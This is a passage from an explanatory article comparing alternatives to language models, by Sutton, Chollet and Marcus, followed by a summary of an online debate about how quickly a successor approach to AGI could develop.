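In his influential 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton argues that methods that make good use of growing compute eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he calls language models both a positive and a negative example of this lesson. They made enormous scaling possible, but he expects the limited supply of human text to hold them back.

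Sutton's main objection to large language models is that their weights stay fixed while people use them. A model can keep notes about a conversation, but nothing it encounters changes the network. Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed, who founded Oak Lab together, think fixed weights can't work because the world is far more complex than any agent, so every agent has to rely on rough approximations and keep adjusting them to the part of the world it is in.

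They reject artificial training data for a similar reason, since people have to decide which data is good. Javed gives the example of a drone that navigates by echoes, like a bat. An expert would have to work out what data to generate, but the drone could learn by flying. This objection applies less to reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming, because models learn from their own attempts, but developers still choose most of the problems and stop the training before release.

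*The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (2022), by Sutton and two colleagues, sets out a twelve-step research programme towards an agent that perceives, acts, judges how well things are going and predicts the effects of its actions. The agent learns all of this continually, without a separate training phase.

Standard networks are bad at learning this way. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, gave networks a long series of tasks, such as telling apart one pair of ImageNet categories after another. The networks gradually lost the ability to learn new tasks, until they did no better than a shallow network. This problem is different from forgetting old tasks.

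Their solution, continual backpropagation, keeps a score for each hidden unit, based on the size of its output and its outgoing weights. A unit with an output of 0.5 and outgoing weights of 0.2 and −0.4 would score 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Every so often, the procedure picks a low-scoring unit, gives it new random incoming weights, and sets its outgoing weights to zero so that the change does not disturb what the network already does. This adds a step to backpropagation and leaves the rest unchanged.

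Sutton's approach would rely much less on collected text. His former student David Silver, who led AlphaZero at DeepMind, takes this furthest. AlphaZero beat the chess program Stockfish without learning from any human games, and Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, wants to extend that approach beyond games. But chess has exact rules and a clear winner, which most real tasks lack.

The chips might change too. An agent in the world receives its experience one moment at a time, which would leave much of a graphics chip idle, as recurrent networks did. Oak Lab aims to build a network with a trillion weights that runs on 20 watts, about a thirty-fifth of the maximum power of one Nvidia H100. But Sutton expects trained agents to carry over, because developers could copy an agent and let the copy continue learning.

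### Chollet's search for programs

Chollet thinks of intelligence as the ability to learn new skills efficiently, and in 2019 he published a set of puzzles, ARC, to test it. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. A program-search system tries combinations of operations from a list, such as rotating a grid or changing a colour, until it finds one that works for every pair.

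The number of possible programs grows quickly with their length. With 50 operations, there are 50⁶, or about 16 billion, six-step programs. If a neural network could narrow each step to five likely operations, only 15,625 would remain. Chollet's company Ndea, founded in 2025, works on combining neural networks with program search in this way. The network would still be trained with backpropagation, but the solution to a puzzle would be a program that a computer can check exactly.

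In June 2024, Chollet said OpenAI had set progress back five to ten years by leading companies to stop publishing their best research and by drawing attention and money away from everything except language models. The secrecy is real, and the second complaint resembles Hooker's hardware lottery. But he gave no calculation for the five to ten years, and his own puzzles provide some of the best evidence against that estimate.

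Within a week of the interview, Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write about 8,000 Python programs for each puzzle and selected the ones that fitted the examples. This solved about half of a public set of ARC puzzles, whereas GPT-4o solved about 5% of a similar set when answering directly. In December 2024 an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% using a very large amount of compute. Chollet suggested that o3 was searching through programs written as chains of thought. On his harder second set of puzzles, the best systems still scored below 30% in October 2025, but Google reported 84.6% for Gemini 3 Deep Think in February 2026. Language models may have drawn money away from program search, but they also became very good at proposing programs.

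### Marcus and hybrid systems

Marcus has argued for decades that neural networks don't apply rules reliably to unfamiliar cases. He favours neurosymbolic AI, in which networks handle perception and language while explicit symbols handle logic. A language model may get a digit wrong when it multiplies two long numbers by itself, but the multiplication will be exact if it writes a line of code and a computer runs it.

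Marcus's 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* was a poor forecast, because deep learning has improved greatly since then. But many language models now write and run code, which he described in 2025 as a vindication of the hybrid approach. Developers kept the models and overcame some of their weaknesses by giving them the kind of tools he recommended.

New hybrid systems haven't clearly done better than ordinary language models. Unreasonable Labs, which adds symbolic reasoning to a language model, says its system designed a strong, flexible, lightweight sheet modelled on a butterfly's wing. When a journalist and an editor at Transformer gave the same problem to Claude Opus 4.8, it produced a similar design that seemed passable to them, though neither is an engineer.

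### What each approach would keep

| Component | LeCun | Sutton | Chollet | Marcus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | Kept | Kept, with an added step | Kept for the network that guides the search | Kept for the neural part |
| Transformers | Kept | Optional | Optional | Usually kept |
| Graphics chips | Kept | Kept for now | Kept for the network, less useful for the search | Kept |
| Data | Web images and text kept, much more video needed | Mostly replaced by the agent's own experience | Puzzles and examples of programs | Text kept, explicit knowledge added |
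| Software | Mostly kept | Partly kept, because most of it assumes separate training | Kept, with new search programs | Kept, with logic tools |
| Trained language models | Useful for captions and for answering questions | Mostly dropped | Useful for proposing programs | Kept |
| Main thing dropped | Predicting tokens or pixels | The separate training phase | Relying on weights alone to solve new problems | Relying on a network alone |

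None of the four would give up neural networks. Sutton's plan comes closest to starting over because he would discard most of the data and, eventually, perhaps the chips. But the table describes the work these researchers are doing now. They use existing tools partly because nothing else is available, and a system that reached human-level intelligence might look quite different.

### How quickly could a successor develop?

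In October 2025, two people who doubted that language models would lead to AGI argued online about how soon another approach might. Yarrow Bouchard had put the chance of AGI within seven years at well under 0.1%, and added that even if someone discovered the right approach soon, getting from conception to a working AGI in that time was "extremely unlikely".

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied with a thought experiment. Suppose someone in 2018 had described an obscure approach from a paper or two and predicted that within seven years it would pass PhD exams in every field and solve problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Most people would have called that extremely unlikely, but it describes what happened between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Byrnes thought the next approach could develop even faster, because researchers now had more compute, better software and many more experts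 in running programs across many chips.

Bouchard pointed out that PyTorch and JAX, which Byrnes had mentioned, already existed in 2018. Byrnes answered that both had improved since. A single PyTorch feature from 2023 could make code run up to twice as fast, and tools for managing large training runs were far better. Another participant objected that engineers had tuned these tools for current methods, and compared Byrnes's argument to expecting improvements in Google's search engine to make language models instantaneous.

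Byrnes accepted that some tools would be useless for a new method, but said others already had uses beyond their original purpose. Programmers built Docker and Kubernetes to package and manage software across many computers in the cloud, and AI developers later used them for training. Scientists also use JAX for calculations unrelated to deep learning. Bouchard agreed about general tools such as Docker, but doubted that PyTorch would help much outside deep learning. For the proposals described above, Byrnes has the better case, since all of them still train neural networks.

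Bouchard also questioned the figure of seven years. Language models had not become AGI in that time, so even people who expected them to become AGI soon were implicitly allowing 9 to 14 years in total. Other starting points gave much longer periods, such as 41 years from backpropagation to AlexNet, or 73 from the first mathematical model of neural networks to AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol. In 2024 LeCun expected his 2022 plan to need at least another decade and probably much more. Sutton gave a 25% chance of understanding intelligence by 2030, eight years after the Alberta Plan.

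Byrnes said his evidence was suggestive, not proof. He thought about 50% was a reasonable starting estimate for seven years or less, and said he would not have objected if Bouchard had said "less than 20%". He added that the right approach might already exist, after years of development that few people had noticed. Bouchard replied that the 0.1% applied to AGI by any route, and that the judgement about a new approach was an intuition with no number attached. By the end, Bouchard said nobody knew which historical comparison was best.

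The lengths depend heavily on the dates:

| End point | Start used in the exchange | Other possible starts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, 2025 | GPT-1, 2018: 7 years | Attention in translation, 2014: 11 years. LSTM, 1997: 28 years |
| AlexNet, 2012 | Backpropagation, 1970: 42 years (Bouchard dated AlexNet to 2011) | Popular use of backpropagation, 1986: 26 years. ImageNet, 2009: 3 years |
| AlphaGo, 2016 | First model of neural networks, 1943: 73 years | Perceptron, 1958: 58 years. Deep networks that learned Atari games, 2013: 3 years |

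The short periods began when researchers already had most of what they needed. The long ones, like the wait between backpropagation and AlexNet, include decades when data, chips or interest were missing. Once somebody finds the missing idea, a new approach that could use today's chips and data would probably develop at a pace closer to that of the short periods. We can't predict from these dates when somebody will find it.

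The examples are also all successes. They leave out approaches such as capsule networks, which never reached an end point, and this makes progress look faster than it is. None of the end points was AGI. The examples are too few and too different to justify 50%, but they support a probability close to zero even less.

Several of Bouchard's other claims were reasonable in October 2025 but soon went out of date:

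| Claim in October 2025 | What happened by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Language models help mathematicians search the literature but have no new ideas | They have proved long-standing open problems |
| AI tools made programmers 19% slower in a METR trial | A METR researcher estimates that coding agents more than double the output of Anthropic's staff |
| Unconventional AI research struggles to find money | LeCun's AMI and Silver's Ineffable Intelligence each raised about $1 billion |
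| Self-driving cars are few and rely on human help | Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles, but no car can drive itself everywhere |

The first two changes make it harder to be confident that language models are a dead end. They also make it more likely that researchers would develop a successor quickly, because they could use language models to write code, run experiments and check proofs.
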